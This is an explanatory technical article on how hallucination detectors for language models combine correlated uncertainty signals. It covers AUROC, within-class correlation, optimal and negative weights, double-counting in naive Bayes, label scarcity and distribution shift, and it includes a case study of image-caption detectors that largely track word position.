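# Combining correlated uncertainty signals in hallucination detectors

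## How hallucination detectors turn signals into a score

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the text reads fluently whether or not it is true. A hallucination is output that is false or that the model's source material does not support. A hallucination detector is a rule that scores each answer for the risk of hallucination. Many detectors calculate this score without looking the answer up, using numerical by-products of generation called signals, such as the probability of each token or the agreement between repeated answers. Designers often combine several signals, hoping that one will detect errors that another misses. But many signals measure overlapping things, so a detector that adds them up can count the same evidence several times.

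### What the experiments count as a hallucination

*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) separates factual errors from answers that depart from the prompt, a supplied document or the model's own reasoning. Experimenters need a definition that makes hallucinations easier to count, so most use questions with known answers and label a reply a hallucination if it is wrong according to the reference answer. Arithmetic slips therefore count as hallucinations, as do invented citations.

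A second language model usually grades the answers. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (UQ stands for uncertainty quantification), Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade short answers and had two people independently label 400 of them. The model agreed with one annotator on 98.8% of the answers and with the other on 96.2%, while the two annotators agreed with each other on 97.5%. In *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) had a judge model grade each answer under three different prompts and kept only the answers with a unanimous verdict. This gives cleaner labels but removes the answers that are hardest to grade, which may make detection somewhat easier.

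Other labelling methods are cruder, and any mistakes in the labels affect a detector's measured accuracy. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, studied image captions, where a hallucination is an object named in the caption but absent from the image. They matched the caption's words against a list of the objects in each image, and had to filter out words like "orange", which usually meant the colour. Bera, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *BEACON*, turned each answer and its reference into vectors and labelled the answer correct if their cosine similarity exceeded 0.85. They concede that similarity is an imperfect measure of correctness, especially when the error is subtle. For example, two sentences that differ only in a date can have nearly identical vectors.

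### The families of signals

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Sydney" (the capital is Canberra). Before writing that word, the model assigned a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A low probability for "Sydney" suggests the answer may be wrong. So does high entropy, which means the probability was spread widely over the alternatives.

Agreement between answers is a second source of evidence. The user asks the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in the generation, and compares the replies. Semantic entropy, the best-known signal of this kind, groups the replies by meaning, so that "Sydney" and "It is Sydney" count as the same answer, and then computes the entropy over the groups. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, put two replies in one group when a language-inference model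 classifies each as implying the other. Ten replies with one meaning give a semantic entropy of 0, and a split of seven to three gives 0.61. Agreement signals miss an error that the model repeats every time, because the replies still match.

Another signal comes from asking the model how confident it is. Chauhan and colleagues had models rate their confidence on a six-step scale from 0 to 1. In a variant called P(True), the model is asked whether its answer is true, and the signal is the probability it assigns to the word "True".

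Attention patterns and hidden states come from inside the model. Attention weights set how much each token draws on each earlier token. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) measures the entropy of these weights at the last token of the answer, on the reasoning that scattered attention means unclear evidence. A hidden state is the vector of numbers that one layer of the model computes for a token, and a probe is a small classifier fitted to such vectors. In the simplest version, which *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) uses as its baseline, the probe multiplies each number in the vector by a fitted weight, adds the products and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting these weights requires labelled answers, so some answers have to be marked before the probe can give a signal.

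The signals a developer can use depend on their access to the model. Agreement and stated confidence need only text. Some commercial providers also return token probabilities, but attention weights and hidden states generally require running the model oneself. Researchers label these levels of access differently. Chauhan and colleagues call a signal black-box only if it needs text alone, and white-box if it needs token probabilities. Chen and colleagues count token probabilities as black-box, while Kang and colleagues put them in an intermediate gray-box class.

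### Two signals from one set of probabilities

The overlap between signals is easiest to see in the token probabilities. Surprisal is −ln p, where p is the probability of the token the model wrote. Entropy is the sum of −p ln p over every token the model could have written, where p is each token's probability. Here are both for the word "Sydney" under three invented distributions.

| Probabilities for the next token | Surprisal | Entropy |
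|---|---|---|
| Sydney 0.60, Canberra 0.30, Melbourne 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Sydney 0.90, Canberra 0.08, Melbourne 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| Sydney 0.60, forty other tokens at 0.01 each | 0.51 | 2.15 |

From the first row to the second, the probability of "Sydney" rises and both signals fall. They almost have to fall together, since both are calculated from that probability. In the third row, the probability of "Sydney" is back at 0.60, so surprisal is the same as in the first row, but entropy more than doubles because the remaining 0.40 is now spread over forty alternatives. Entropy therefore contains some information that surprisal lacks, although much of the information is shared.

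Other pairs of signals are fully redundant. Liu and colleagues reduce each distribution to five numbers: the probability of the written token, its surprisal, the entropy, the highest probability in the distribution and the gap between the top two probabilities. Their model always wrote its most probable token, so the written token's probability is also the highest probability, and surprisal is the negative logarithm of that value. Three of the five numbers therefore carry the same information. Scores for whole answers can be redundant too. Kang and colleagues note that perplexity measures the same quantity as the average log-probability per token, on an exponential scale. A detector that already uses one gains no evidence from adding the other.

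### AUROC and AUPRC

Bouchard and Chauhan flag an answer when its confidence score drops below a threshold. Raising the threshold catches more hallucinations but also flags more correct answers. To compare signals without choosing a threshold, researchers report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a lower confidence score than a randomly chosen correct one.

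AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each with one hallucinated and one correct answer, in which the hallucinated answer has the higher risk score. If two hallucinated answers have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct ones have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the hallucinated answer scores higher in five of the six pairs. The exception is 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so perplexity and average log-probability must have the same AUROC once both are set up so that higher values mean higher risk. A signal with an AUROC of 0.3 is still useful because reversing it gives 0.7.

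AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises what share of the flagged answers are hallucinated as the detector flags more answers. Its chance level is the share of hallucinations in the data, so a raw AUPRC is hard to interpret without that share. In the caption experiments of Chen and colleagues, token entropy had an AUPRC of 0.451 for one model and 0.297 for another, about twice the chance levels of 0.228 and 0.151. AUPRC also depends on which class is the target. Liu and colleagues compute it for finding incorrect answers, whereas Kang and colleagues describe it as a measure of how well a method puts correct answers first.

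Signals with a common origin can still differ considerably in AUROC. In *HaluNet*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared detectors on 284 answers labelled by three human annotators. Average token surprisal had an AUROC of 0.598, and predictive entropy 0.737. On those answers, the spread over alternatives apparently provided much more useful evidence than the probability of the chosen words, which provided rather little.

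### Three ways to combine signals

Fixed pooling adds or averages the signals with weights that the designer sets in advance. A logistic combination fits the weights to labelled answers and passes the weighted sum through the logistic function:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …)),

where the s are the signals, the w their weights and b a constant. Stacking first trains a separate detector on each signal or internal representation and then fits a second model to their outputs, as Miyazato, Kitada and Harada (2026), in *EnsemHalDet*, did with hidden states and attention heads.

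### Why correlation needs measuring within each class

The obvious check for double-counting is to correlate the signals with each other. Done across all answers at once, this check misleads. Any two signals that work will correlate, because both run high on hallucinated answers and low on correct ones. Eight invented answers make the point:

| | Signal A and signal B for each answer | A + B |
|---|---|---|
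| Hallucinated | (5, 5), (5, 9), (9, 5), (9, 9) | 10, 14, 14, 18 |
| Correct | (2, 2), (2, 6), (6, 2), (6, 6) | 4, 8, 8, 12 |

Signals A and B are independent among the hallucinated answers and among the correct ones, so their within-class correlation is zero in both groups. Their correlation across all eight answers is 0.36, which comes entirely from the label. Dropping B as partly redundant because of that overall correlation would be a mistake, since each signal alone has an AUROC of 0.75 and their sum reaches 0.94.

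The overall correlation also depends on the share of answers that are hallucinated. If that share were one in ten instead of one in two, the correlation would drop to 0.17, even though neither signal had changed.

A second signal adds little when it makes the same errors as the first, scoring high on the same correct answers or low on the same hallucinated ones. Within-class correlation measures this overlap in errors. If B were a copy of A, the correlation within each class would be 1 and the sum would stay at 0.75. When the correlation is below 1, the gain depends on the strength of each signal as well as on the correlation.

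Published correlations are often computed over hallucinated and correct outputs together, so they include some correlation due to the shared label, which can be roughly estimated. Chen and colleagues report correlations of at least 0.69 among four caption detectors, computed over objects of both classes. For their main model, about 23% of the objects were hallucinated, and the four AUROCs were near 0.82. If the scores in each class followed bell curves of equal width, the shared label alone would produce a correlation of about 0.2, and an overall correlation of 0.69 would fall to about 0.6 within each class. So these detectors' scores rise and fall together mostly for some reason other than the label.

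### The best single signal

The natural baseline for a combination of signals is the best single signal, meaning the one with the highest AUROC on the task. The best signal changes from task to task. When Kang and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, stated confidence outperformed P(True) on trivia questions (AUROC 0.836 vs. 0.772) but did worse on school mathematics (0.652 vs. 0.833).

It therefore matters which data are used to choose the best single signal. Chauhan and colleagues compare against the signal that did best on the test answers themselves. Nobody can choose that way in practice, because the labels of future answers are unknown, and with more than a dozen candidates, some of the winner's lead is probably luck. They note that this baseline is stronger than a realistic one, so it is harder for a combination to beat. They add that finding the best single signal also takes labelled answers,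 and the same labels are enough to fit a combination, so combining signals takes little extra work.

A combination of signals can do better or worse than the best single signal. Fixed pooling is risky because a plain average gives a poor signal as much weight as a good one and counts three near-copies of one signal three times. Fitted weights should be safer, since a logistic combination can reproduce the best single signal by setting every other weight to zero. If it still does clearly worse than that signal on new answers, the likely causes are too few labelled answers to estimate the weights well, or new answers that differ from the ones used for fitting.

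## A constructed example: two overlapping signals

We can use a small artificial example to work out when a second signal helps a detector and when it hurts. Suppose a signal's scores are normally distributed among both correct and hallucinated answers, with the same spread but a higher mean for hallucinated ones. Real signals are less tidy, but this assumption lets us calculate every AUROC from a few formulas, without sampling noise.

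### One signal

Scale the signal so that its standard deviation is 1 within each class and its mean among correct answers is 0. Its mean among hallucinated answers is then the class separation, d. Now pick one hallucinated and one correct answer at random and subtract the correct answer's score from the hallucinated answer's score. The difference has mean d and variance 1 + 1 = 2, and AUROC is the probability that it is positive:

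AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The example uses two signals. Signal 1 has a separation of 1.2 and so an AUROC of 0.802. Signal 2 has a separation of 0.6 and an AUROC of 0.664.

These strengths are realistic. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) measured the separation between factual and hallucinated answers in the hidden states of three language models on three datasets. Along the line joining the two classes' mean hidden states, the classes were 1.2 to 1.6 standard deviations apart. The formula converts those separations to AUROCs of 0.802 to 0.871, and the measured values ran from 0.802 to 0.873. The ranges nearly match even though statistical tests rejected a normal distribution in all nine combinations of model and dataset, so the formula seems to tolerate moderate departures from normality.

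### The plain sum

Let r be the within-class correlation of the two signals, the same in both classes. Their sum has a mean of d₁ + d₂ among hallucinated answers and a variance of 1 + 1 + 2r. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives the separation of the sum:

d(sum) = (d₁ + d₂)/√(2(1 + r)).

With r = 0.8, the mean is 1.8 and the standard deviation is √3.6, or 1.90. This gives a separation of 0.95 and an AUROC of 0.749, well below the 0.802 of signal 1 alone. Signal 2 is better than chance, but adding it makes the detector worse because it has only half the separation of signal 1 and its noise mostly affects the same answers as signal 1's noise.

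Setting d(sum) above d₁ and rearranging gives the condition under which the plain sum beats signal 1:

d₂/d₁ > √(2(1 + r)) − 1.

For the sum to help when the signals are uncorrelated, the weaker one must have at least 41% of the stronger one's separation. This threshold rises to 73% at r = 0.5 and 90% at r = 0.8. It is 79% at r = 0.6, roughly the within-class correlation estimated earlier for the caption detectors of Chen and colleagues. In the example the ratio is 50%, so the sum helps only if r is below 0.125. Adding two equally strong signals always helps unless they are exact copies, so plain addition is much safer when signals are similar in strength.

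Even independent signals can add less than one might expect. Medical statisticians have studied the same question for decades, using blood markers to detect disease. Bansal and Pepe (2011), in *When Does Combining Markers Improve Classification Performance*, started from a marker with an AUROC of 0.7, modelled on a blood test for ovarian cancer. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, it detects 18.3% of cancers. With the best possible combination, adding an independent marker with an AUROC of 0.6 raises detection to 20.6%, and adding one with an AUROC of 0.7 raises it to 27.6%.

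### The best weights, and why one is negative

A weighted sum w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ has a mean of w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ among hallucinated answers and a variance of w₁² + w₂² + 2r·w₁w₂. The weights that make the mean as large as possible relative to the standard deviation are proportional to the inverse of the signals' covariance matrix times their separations. For two signals, that comes to

w₁ ∝ d₁ − r·d₂ and w₂ ∝ d₂ − r·d₁,

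and the resulting separation satisfies

d(best)² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2r·d₁d₂)/(1 − r²).

This combination is Fisher's linear discriminant. *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019) credits Su and Liu with proving in 1993 that, for normally distributed markers with proportional covariance matrices, no other linear combination catches more cases at any false positive rate. If the two covariance matrices are equal, no nonlinear combination catches more either.

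The correlation may differ between hallucinated and correct answers. Sabroso-Lasa, Esteban and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the role of correlation among markers in prediction models*, derived a formula for the highest AUROC that a linear combination can reach in that case. The two correlations enter the formula only as a sum, so r in the equations above can stand for their average. Kundu, Mazumdar and Ferket (2017), in *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models*, simulated populations of 100,000 people with two predictors whose separations were 0.5 and 1.0. Fitted logistic models had AUROCs of 0.770 when the within-class correlation was 0.2 and 0.795 when it was −0.1, both within 0.001 of the formula's value.

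The weights are 1.2 − 0.48 = 0.72 for signal 1 and 0.6 − 0.96 = −0.36 for signal 2, a ratio of 2 to −1. The best detector therefore subtracts signal 2, even though signal 2 rises with hallucination. The squared separation is 0.648/0.36 = 1.8, and the AUROC is 0.829.

Two answers that both score 1.2 on signal 1 illustrate why. The first scores 1.5 on signal 2, and the second scores 0.6. Correct answers that score 1.5 on signal 2 average 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 on signal 1, so the first answer's 1.2 is typical of them. Its pair of scores is exactly as likely for a correct answer as for a hallucinated one. The second answer's 1.2 on signal 1 is harder to explain as shared noise, and its pair of scores is about 2.5 times as likely for a hallucinated answer as for a correct one.

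A signal used this way is called a suppressor because it cancels noise in another signal. For instance, total surprisal tends to grow with the length of an answer, whether or not the answer is true. If hallucinated answers are also slightly longer on average, length alone is a weak sign of hallucination. But a detector that already uses total surprisal may do best by subtracting length.

Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, trace the opposite signs to how a fit treats the common part of two features and the difference between them. Their argument also applies to this example. The separations, 1.2 and 0.6, can be written as 0.9 + 0.3 and 0.9 − 0.3. The best weights divide the common part, 0.9, by 1 + r = 1.8 and the difference part, 0.3, by 1 − r = 0.2, which gives 0.5 and 1.5. Signal 1 therefore gets a weight of 0.5 + 1.5 =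 2, and signal 2 gets 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. As r approaches 1, 1 − r shrinks and the fit magnifies the difference more.

More data does not remove such signs. Sharma and colleagues used 81 features to predict the temperature at which materials become superconducting. The mean and geometric mean of atomic mass correlate with that temperature in the same direction, but their weights had opposite signs even with 200 data points per feature. A negative weight is therefore poor evidence that a signal is useless or misleading when used alone.

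In the next table, the separations stay at 1.2 and 0.6 while the correlation varies. The weight column gives the best weight on signal 2 when signal 1 has a weight of 1.

| Within-class correlation | AUROC, plain sum | AUROC, best weights | Weight on signal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.816 | 0.829 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.790 | 0.810 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.769 | 0.802 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.749 | 0.829 | −0.50 |
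| 0.95 | 0.740 | 0.932 | −0.86 |

The plain sum gets steadily worse as the correlation rises. The best combination gets worse until r = d₂/d₁, here 0.5, where signal 2 adds nothing and its weight is zero. Beyond that point its weight is negative and the AUROC rises again. Bansal and Pepe found the same turning point. The formula given by Sabroso-Lasa and colleagues also puts the minimum at r = d₂/d₁, although they describe independence as the least favourable case for markers of unequal strength. Their description holds only if the weaker marker cannot discriminate at all, since only then is d₂/d₁ zero.

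A signal that is uninformative on its own can still improve the combined detector. If signal 2 had a separation of 0 and a correlation of 0.8 with signal 1, the best weights would be in the ratio 1 to −0.8 and the AUROC would be 0.921. A developer who discards every signal with an AUROC near 0.5 could therefore lose useful information. But these large gains depend on knowing the correlation accurately and on the correlation staying the same.

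Economists do a similar calculation when they combine forecasts. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, traces the method to Bates and Granger, who in 1969 chose weights to minimise the variance of the combined forecast's error. Suppose two unbiased forecasts have errors with standard deviations of 1 and 2 and a correlation of 0.8. The plain average has an error variance of 2.05, about twice that of the better forecast alone. The best weights, 1.33 and −0.33, reduce the error variance to 0.8. According to *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025), Radchenko and colleagues showed in 2023 that negative weights are likely whenever the forecasts are highly correlated and the weights are unconstrained.

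### Counting the same evidence several times

The naive Bayes classifier weights each signal by its strength but treats the signals as independent within each class. In the example, its weights are in the ratio 2 to 1, the same as the separations, and its AUROC at r = 0.8 is 0.771. That is better than the plain sum but worse than signal 1 alone, because the weights ignore the overlap between the signals.

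*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which weighs evidence on whether AI systems are conscious, illustrates the problem with a story from Wittgenstein. A man doubts a newspaper report and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. The second copy gives him no new evidence. A different newspaper that relied on the same wire report would give him a little, though less than an independent one.

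Suppose 20% of a model's answers are hallucinated and a certain warning is four times as likely on a hallucinated answer as on a correct one (a likelihood ratio of 4). Before the warning, the odds of hallucination are 1 to 4. The warning multiplies them by 4, which makes them 1 to 1, or a 50% probability. If the detector receives the same warning under two names and multiplies twice, the odds become 4 to 1, or 80%. Multiplying three times makes them 16 to 1, or 94%. A developer who withholds every answer above 75% risk would then withhold all the answers with this warning, even though half of them are correct.

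When there is only one underlying signal, adding exact copies of it doesn't change the ranking or the AUROC. It does worsen calibration, the match between the stated risk and the actual share of hallucinations.

Once the copied signal competes with another, the ranking suffers too. Take a strong signal with a separation of 1.2 and average it with k near-copies of a weak one. Each copy has a separation of 0.6 and is independent of the strong signal, but the copies have a correlation of 0.95 with each other. The separation of the average is

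(1.2 + 0.6k)/√(1 + k + 0.95k(k − 1)).

| Near-copies of the weak signal (k) | AUROC of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.816 |
| 2 | 0.778 |
| 3 | 0.752 |
| 4 | 0.735 |
| 5 | 0.724 |

With one weak signal, the average has a higher AUROC than the strong signal alone, which scores 0.802. With two copies of the weak signal, the average falls below 0.802, and as k grows, it falls towards 0.668, roughly the weak signal's own AUROC. Extra copies do no harm under the best weights. With five copies, each gets about a tenth of the strong signal's weight, and the AUROC is 0.830, almost the same as with one.

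More training data cannot fix this error in naive Bayes, because it comes from assuming that the features are independent. *Induction of Selective Bayesian Classifiers* (2013) gives an example with eight possible inputs that naive Bayes learns easily. If one feature is duplicated, the classifier always gets one of the eight wrong, however many training cases it sees. *Budgeted Learning of Naive-Bayes Classifiers* (2012) reports a loss on real data as well. On the standard "votes" dataset, naive Bayes did worse with all the features than with the single best one.

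However, double-counting does not always noticeably hurt performance. *Induction of Selective Bayesian Classifiers* also reports that naive Bayes performs well in many domains where the features clearly depend on one another. One likely reason is that a yes-or-no verdict is correct as long as the probability falls on the right side of the threshold, and an exaggerated probability often does.

### What a fitted combination can guarantee

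Fitting a logistic combination finds the weights that maximise the likelihood, which is the probability the model gives to the observed labels. Setting the weight of signal 2 to zero gives the same model as using signal 1 alone, so adding signal 2 cannot lower the maximum likelihood. With unlimited labelled answers from the same distribution as the new ones, adding a signal cannot reduce the likelihood on the new answers either.

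The guarantee covers likelihood, and it extends to AUROC if the true probability of hallucination given the signals follows the logistic formula. The fitted risk then equals that probability, and *Combining several screening tests* proves that ranking by it gives the highest possible ROC curve at every point. Bansal and Pepe note that normal signals with equal covariance in both classes meet this condition. With enough labels, a logistic fit to the example would therefore recover the weights 2 and −1 and reach an AUROC of 0.829.

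In practice, a fitted combination can still do worse than the best single signal. The most likely causes are too few labels and a change in the data distribution, but the wrong functional form or a training objective other than AUROC can also cause this.

### Too few labels

Suppose there are N labelled answers, half of them hallucinated, and p signals with a known covariance matrix. Rescale the signals so that they are uncorrelated with variance 1. Each class mean then has an error variance of 2/N, so each estimated separation has an error variance of 4/N. Across p signals, these errors add about 4p/N to the squared length of the weight vector, without adding any real separation on average. If perfect weights would give a separation of d, the fitted ones give roughly

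d²/√(d² + 4p/N).

If one of 20 signals has a separation of 1.2 and the other 19 add nothing, then with 100 labelled answers the formula gives 1.44/√(1.44 + 0.8) = 0.96. This corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.75, compared with 0.80 for the good signal alone. The AUROC rises to 0.787 with 400 labels and 0.796 with 1,000. For the combination to match the good signal's AUROC at 100 labels, the 19 extra signals would have to add enough information to raise the AUROC under perfect weights to about 0.84.

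The approximation agrees closely with a simulation by Pepe, Cai and colleagues (2005), in *Combining Predictors for Classification using the Area Under the ROC Curve*. They drew 50 cases and 50 controls with two independent markers, each with a separation of 1, and fitted a logistic combination. Its average AUROC over 500 repetitions was 0.838, compared with 0.837 from the approximation. Perfect weights would give 0.841, so with two markers and 100 labels, estimation error lowers the AUROC by only about 0.003.

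A developer rarely knows the covariance matrix, and estimating it is the harder part. Lee and colleagues studied hidden states with about 4,000 dimensions. A one-dimensional detector that used only the difference between the class means, and so ignored covariance, had an average AUROC of 0.834. Fisher's discriminant with a stabilised covariance estimate reached 0.920. Logistic regression reached 0.928 without a penalty on large weights and 0.952 with a strong one. When Lee and colleagues rescaled the hidden states to remove all estimated correlation before the penalised fit, the AUROC fell to 0.790, because the rescaling amplified directions that held mostly noise.

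With 200 or fewer labels, a detector limited to three directions in the hidden states outperformed logistic regression on all their dimensions, but with 500 or more, the full logistic regression did better. Lee and colleagues tested the methods on ready-made factual and hallucinated answers, which are probably easier to judge than what a model has just generated.

A shortage of labels is a bigger problem when the signals are correlated. Sharma and colleagues use the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of one feature's variance that the other features can predict. For two signals with a correlation of 0.8, the factor is 2.8. At 0.95 it is 10.3, just above the 10 that statisticians often treat as severe. The weights are therefore least stable in the bottom row of the correlation table, where the AUROC is 0.932. In medicine, *Optimizing the diagnostic power with gastric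 emptying scintigraphy at multiple time points* likewise reports that small samples cause large variation in both the best weights and the resulting AUROC.

Forecasters have long faced this trade-off. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reports that Bates and Granger's weights perform poorly in practice. It quotes Stock and Watson's 2004 term, the "forecast combination puzzle", for the repeated finding that simple averages beat more sophisticated methods. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) reviews the most popular explanation, estimation error. Estimated weights can vary so much that they are often further from the true optimum than equal weights are. The possible gain from optimizing the weights may also be too small to offset that error.

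This lesson transfers only partly to hallucination detectors. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) cites an analysis by Smith and Wallis in which the simple average performs best if the best weights are close to equal. Professional forecasts of the same quantity may well be similar in quality, but hallucination signals often differ widely in strength, as they do in the example, and equal weights are then far from the best ones. A plain average is sensible for a handful of comparable signals and few labels, but it is a poor default for signals of widely differing strength.

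### A change in the correlation

Suppose a developer has unlimited labels, fits the weights 2 and −1 at a correlation of 0.8, and then uses the detector on answers where the correlation is 0. Each signal's separation and spread stay the same. The weighted sum still has a mean of 1.8 among hallucinated answers, but its variance rises from 1.8 to 5 because subtracting signal 2 now adds noise instead of cancelling it. The weighted sum's AUROC falls from 0.829 to 0.715, while the plain sum's AUROC rises from 0.749 to 0.816.

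| Detector | Weights (signal 1 : signal 2) | AUROC at r = 0.8 | AUROC at r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal 1 alone | 1 : 0 | 0.802 | 0.802 |
| Plain sum | 1 : 1 | 0.749 | 0.816 |
| Naive Bayes | 2 : 1 | 0.771 | 0.829 |
| Best weights at r = 0.8 | 2 : −1 | 0.829 | 0.715 |
| Same fit with a ridge penalty | 2.8 : −1 | 0.825 | 0.744 |

The best achievable AUROC happens to be 0.829 at both correlations, so detection is equally hard at both, and only the sign of signal 2's weight needs to change.

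The last row adds a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. In this example it adds 0.1 to each variance before the fit, so the difference between the signals is divided by 0.3 instead of 0.2. Compared with the unpenalized fit, the penalty lowers AUROC by 0.004 at the original correlation and raises it by 0.029 after the correlation changes. Forbidding negative weights is a stronger precaution. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) notes more generally that weights of either sign can cancel shared errors but may be unstable, while non-negative weights rule out subtraction. In the example, the best non-negative weights at r = 0.8 are 1 and 0, so the detector's AUROC stays at 0.802 whatever happens to the correlation, and the improvement to 0.829 is lost.

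Fitted weights can remain valid when the correlation changes. In one set of simulations, Kundu and colleagues fixed the effect of each predictor on a person's risk and varied only the correlation between the predictors, from −0.2 to 0.4. The AUROC ranged from 0.639 to 0.676, but a model fitted in any of the five populations did as well in the others as the model fitted there. In another set, they fixed the predictors' means and spreads among cases and among controls, as the example here does. No model from another population beat the local one in either set. The old weights remain right if a given pair of scores still implies the same risk, even though the AUROC may change.

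Developers have reason to expect the harmful kind of change, because the relation between signals and errors can depend on the task and on how the answers were produced. Lee and colleagues found that the direction they fitted on ready-made answers scored 0.477, no better than chance, on answers a model generated itself.

### The wrong formula or the wrong objective

The logistic formula assumes that each extra unit of a signal changes the log-odds of hallucination by the same amount. This assumption fails if, for example, very short and very long answers are both riskier than medium-length ones, because no single weight on length can describe that pattern.

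The weights that maximize likelihood may not maximize AUROC. A hallucinated answer with a stated risk of 1% lowers the log-likelihood twice as much as one with a stated risk of 10%, because ln 100 is twice ln 10. AUROC depends only on how many pairs of answers are in the wrong order. A few extreme scores can therefore shift the weights towards values that raise the likelihood but put more pairs in the wrong order.

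Pepe and colleagues found this in real data. They took protein measurements from 167 men with prostate cancer and 81 without, and combined the proteins two at a time. Most pairs gave similar results whether the weights maximised the likelihood or AUROC. But for some pairs, the logistic combination had a higher likelihood than the better of its two proteins but a worse ROC curve. They treated the data as the whole population in this comparison, so a shortage of labels cannot explain the worse curves.

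They recommend choosing the weights that maximise AUROC directly. In the data used for fitting, the combination cannot rank worse than its best single signal, because using that signal alone is one of the options. This method also loses little when the logistic formula is correct. In their simulation with 50 cases and 50 controls, both methods averaged 0.838. But the resulting score is not a probability, so a developer who wants to withhold answers above a stated risk would still need labelled answers to convert it into one.

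## Image-caption detectors that all track word position

In image captioning, Chen and colleagues traced much of the correlation between uncertainty signals to word position. Four of the seven signals they tested rise for words later in the caption, which are also more likely to be hallucinated.

### The task and the seven signals

A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and answers in text. Chen and colleagues at Princeton University had six open models describe 5,000 photographs from MSCOCO, a public collection that lists the objects in each picture. When a description first mentions an object, a detector scores the risk that the object is absent from the photograph. Their main results are for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which hallucinated 22.8% of the objects it named.

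The model cuts an image into patches and computes hidden states for each patch, much as it does for each token. All the signals except surprisal and entropy use hidden states or attention weights.

| Signal | What raises the risk score | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | The word had a low probability | 0.722 | 0.447 |
| Entropy | The probability was spread over many words | 0.736 | 0.451 |
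| Internal Confidence | No image patch, decoded into words, strongly predicts the object | 0.748 | 0.504 |
| Contextual Lens | No patch's hidden state closely resembles the word's | 0.823 | 0.536 |
| GLSim | The word's hidden state is unlike those of the prompt's last token and the best-matching patches | 0.828 | 0.544 |
| SVAR | Attention to the image patches is low | 0.814 | 0.493 |
| PAS | Attention to earlier caption words is high | 0.834 | 0.514 |
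| Position | The word comes late in the caption | 0.832 | 0.509 |
| Position divided by caption length | The word comes late relative to the caption's length | 0.846 | 0.563 |

*GLSim* (Park and Li, 2025) itself combines two measures with fixed weights. It uses the prompt token to measure how well an object fits the whole image and the patches to measure how well it matches a particular region.

### Position as a detector

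Position is the number of tokens from the start of the caption to the word. It uses neither the image nor the meaning of the text, yet its AUROC of 0.832 almost equals the 0.834 of PAS, the best internal signal. Position divided by caption length outperforms all seven signals on both measures, but a detector can compute it only once the caption is complete.

Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons why objects named later are more likely to be hallucinated. Models may name large, obvious objects before small ones, which are harder to recognise. They may also infer new objects from those already named. After writing "plate" and "fork", for example, a model might add a knife that isn't there.

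Labelling errors could be a third reason. The word-matching method counts "people" as a hallucination if a caption calls an empty park a great place for people to enjoy the afternoon. If captions tend to end with remarks like this, position will look like a better signal than it is. To check, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 filter out words that did not refer to objects in the image. This removed 10–15% of the objects for three of the models, but the signals performed about the same relative to each other.

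### Why four signals rise with position

The scores of the four caption detectors mentioned earlier (Contextual Lens, GLSim, SVAR and PAS) correlate with each other at 0.69 or more, mostly for reasons other than the shared label. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, all four have rank correlations of at least 0.70 with word position. Internal Confidence, surprisal and entropy have correlations of at most 0.43 with word position and with the four detectors' scores.

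For the two attention signals, some of the link to position is arithmetic, because the attention weights for a token must sum to 1. If a model spreads its attention evenly over 600 image and prompt tokens and all earlier caption tokens, 20 earlier caption tokens get 20/620 of the attention, or 3%, while 100 get 100/700, or 14%. The image's share shrinks as the caption's share grows, so both signals rise even if nothing about the object has changed. Real attention is uneven, but its weights must also sum to 1.

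Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, explain their signal differently, arguing that a model hallucinates when it relies on its own earlier words instead of the image. However, their results also fit the arithmetic explanation. Using first-layer attention in LLaVA-1.5-7B, they got an AUROC of 0.842 from attention to earlier caption words, 0.841 from attention to the image and 0.839 from attention to the instructions. Even attention to the marker at the start of the text, which has no content, reached 0.831. Chen and colleagues measured 0.834 for word position with the same model on their own sample.

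Hoang-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint makes these scores correlate. They still conclude that caption attention and image attention are not redundant, because their average AUROCs over three models differ (0.848 vs. 0.821). This difference does not rule out redundancy, because a noisier copy of a signal also has a lower AUROC and adds nothing to the original. To show that two signals are complementary, one has to show that a detector with both does better than a detector with one.

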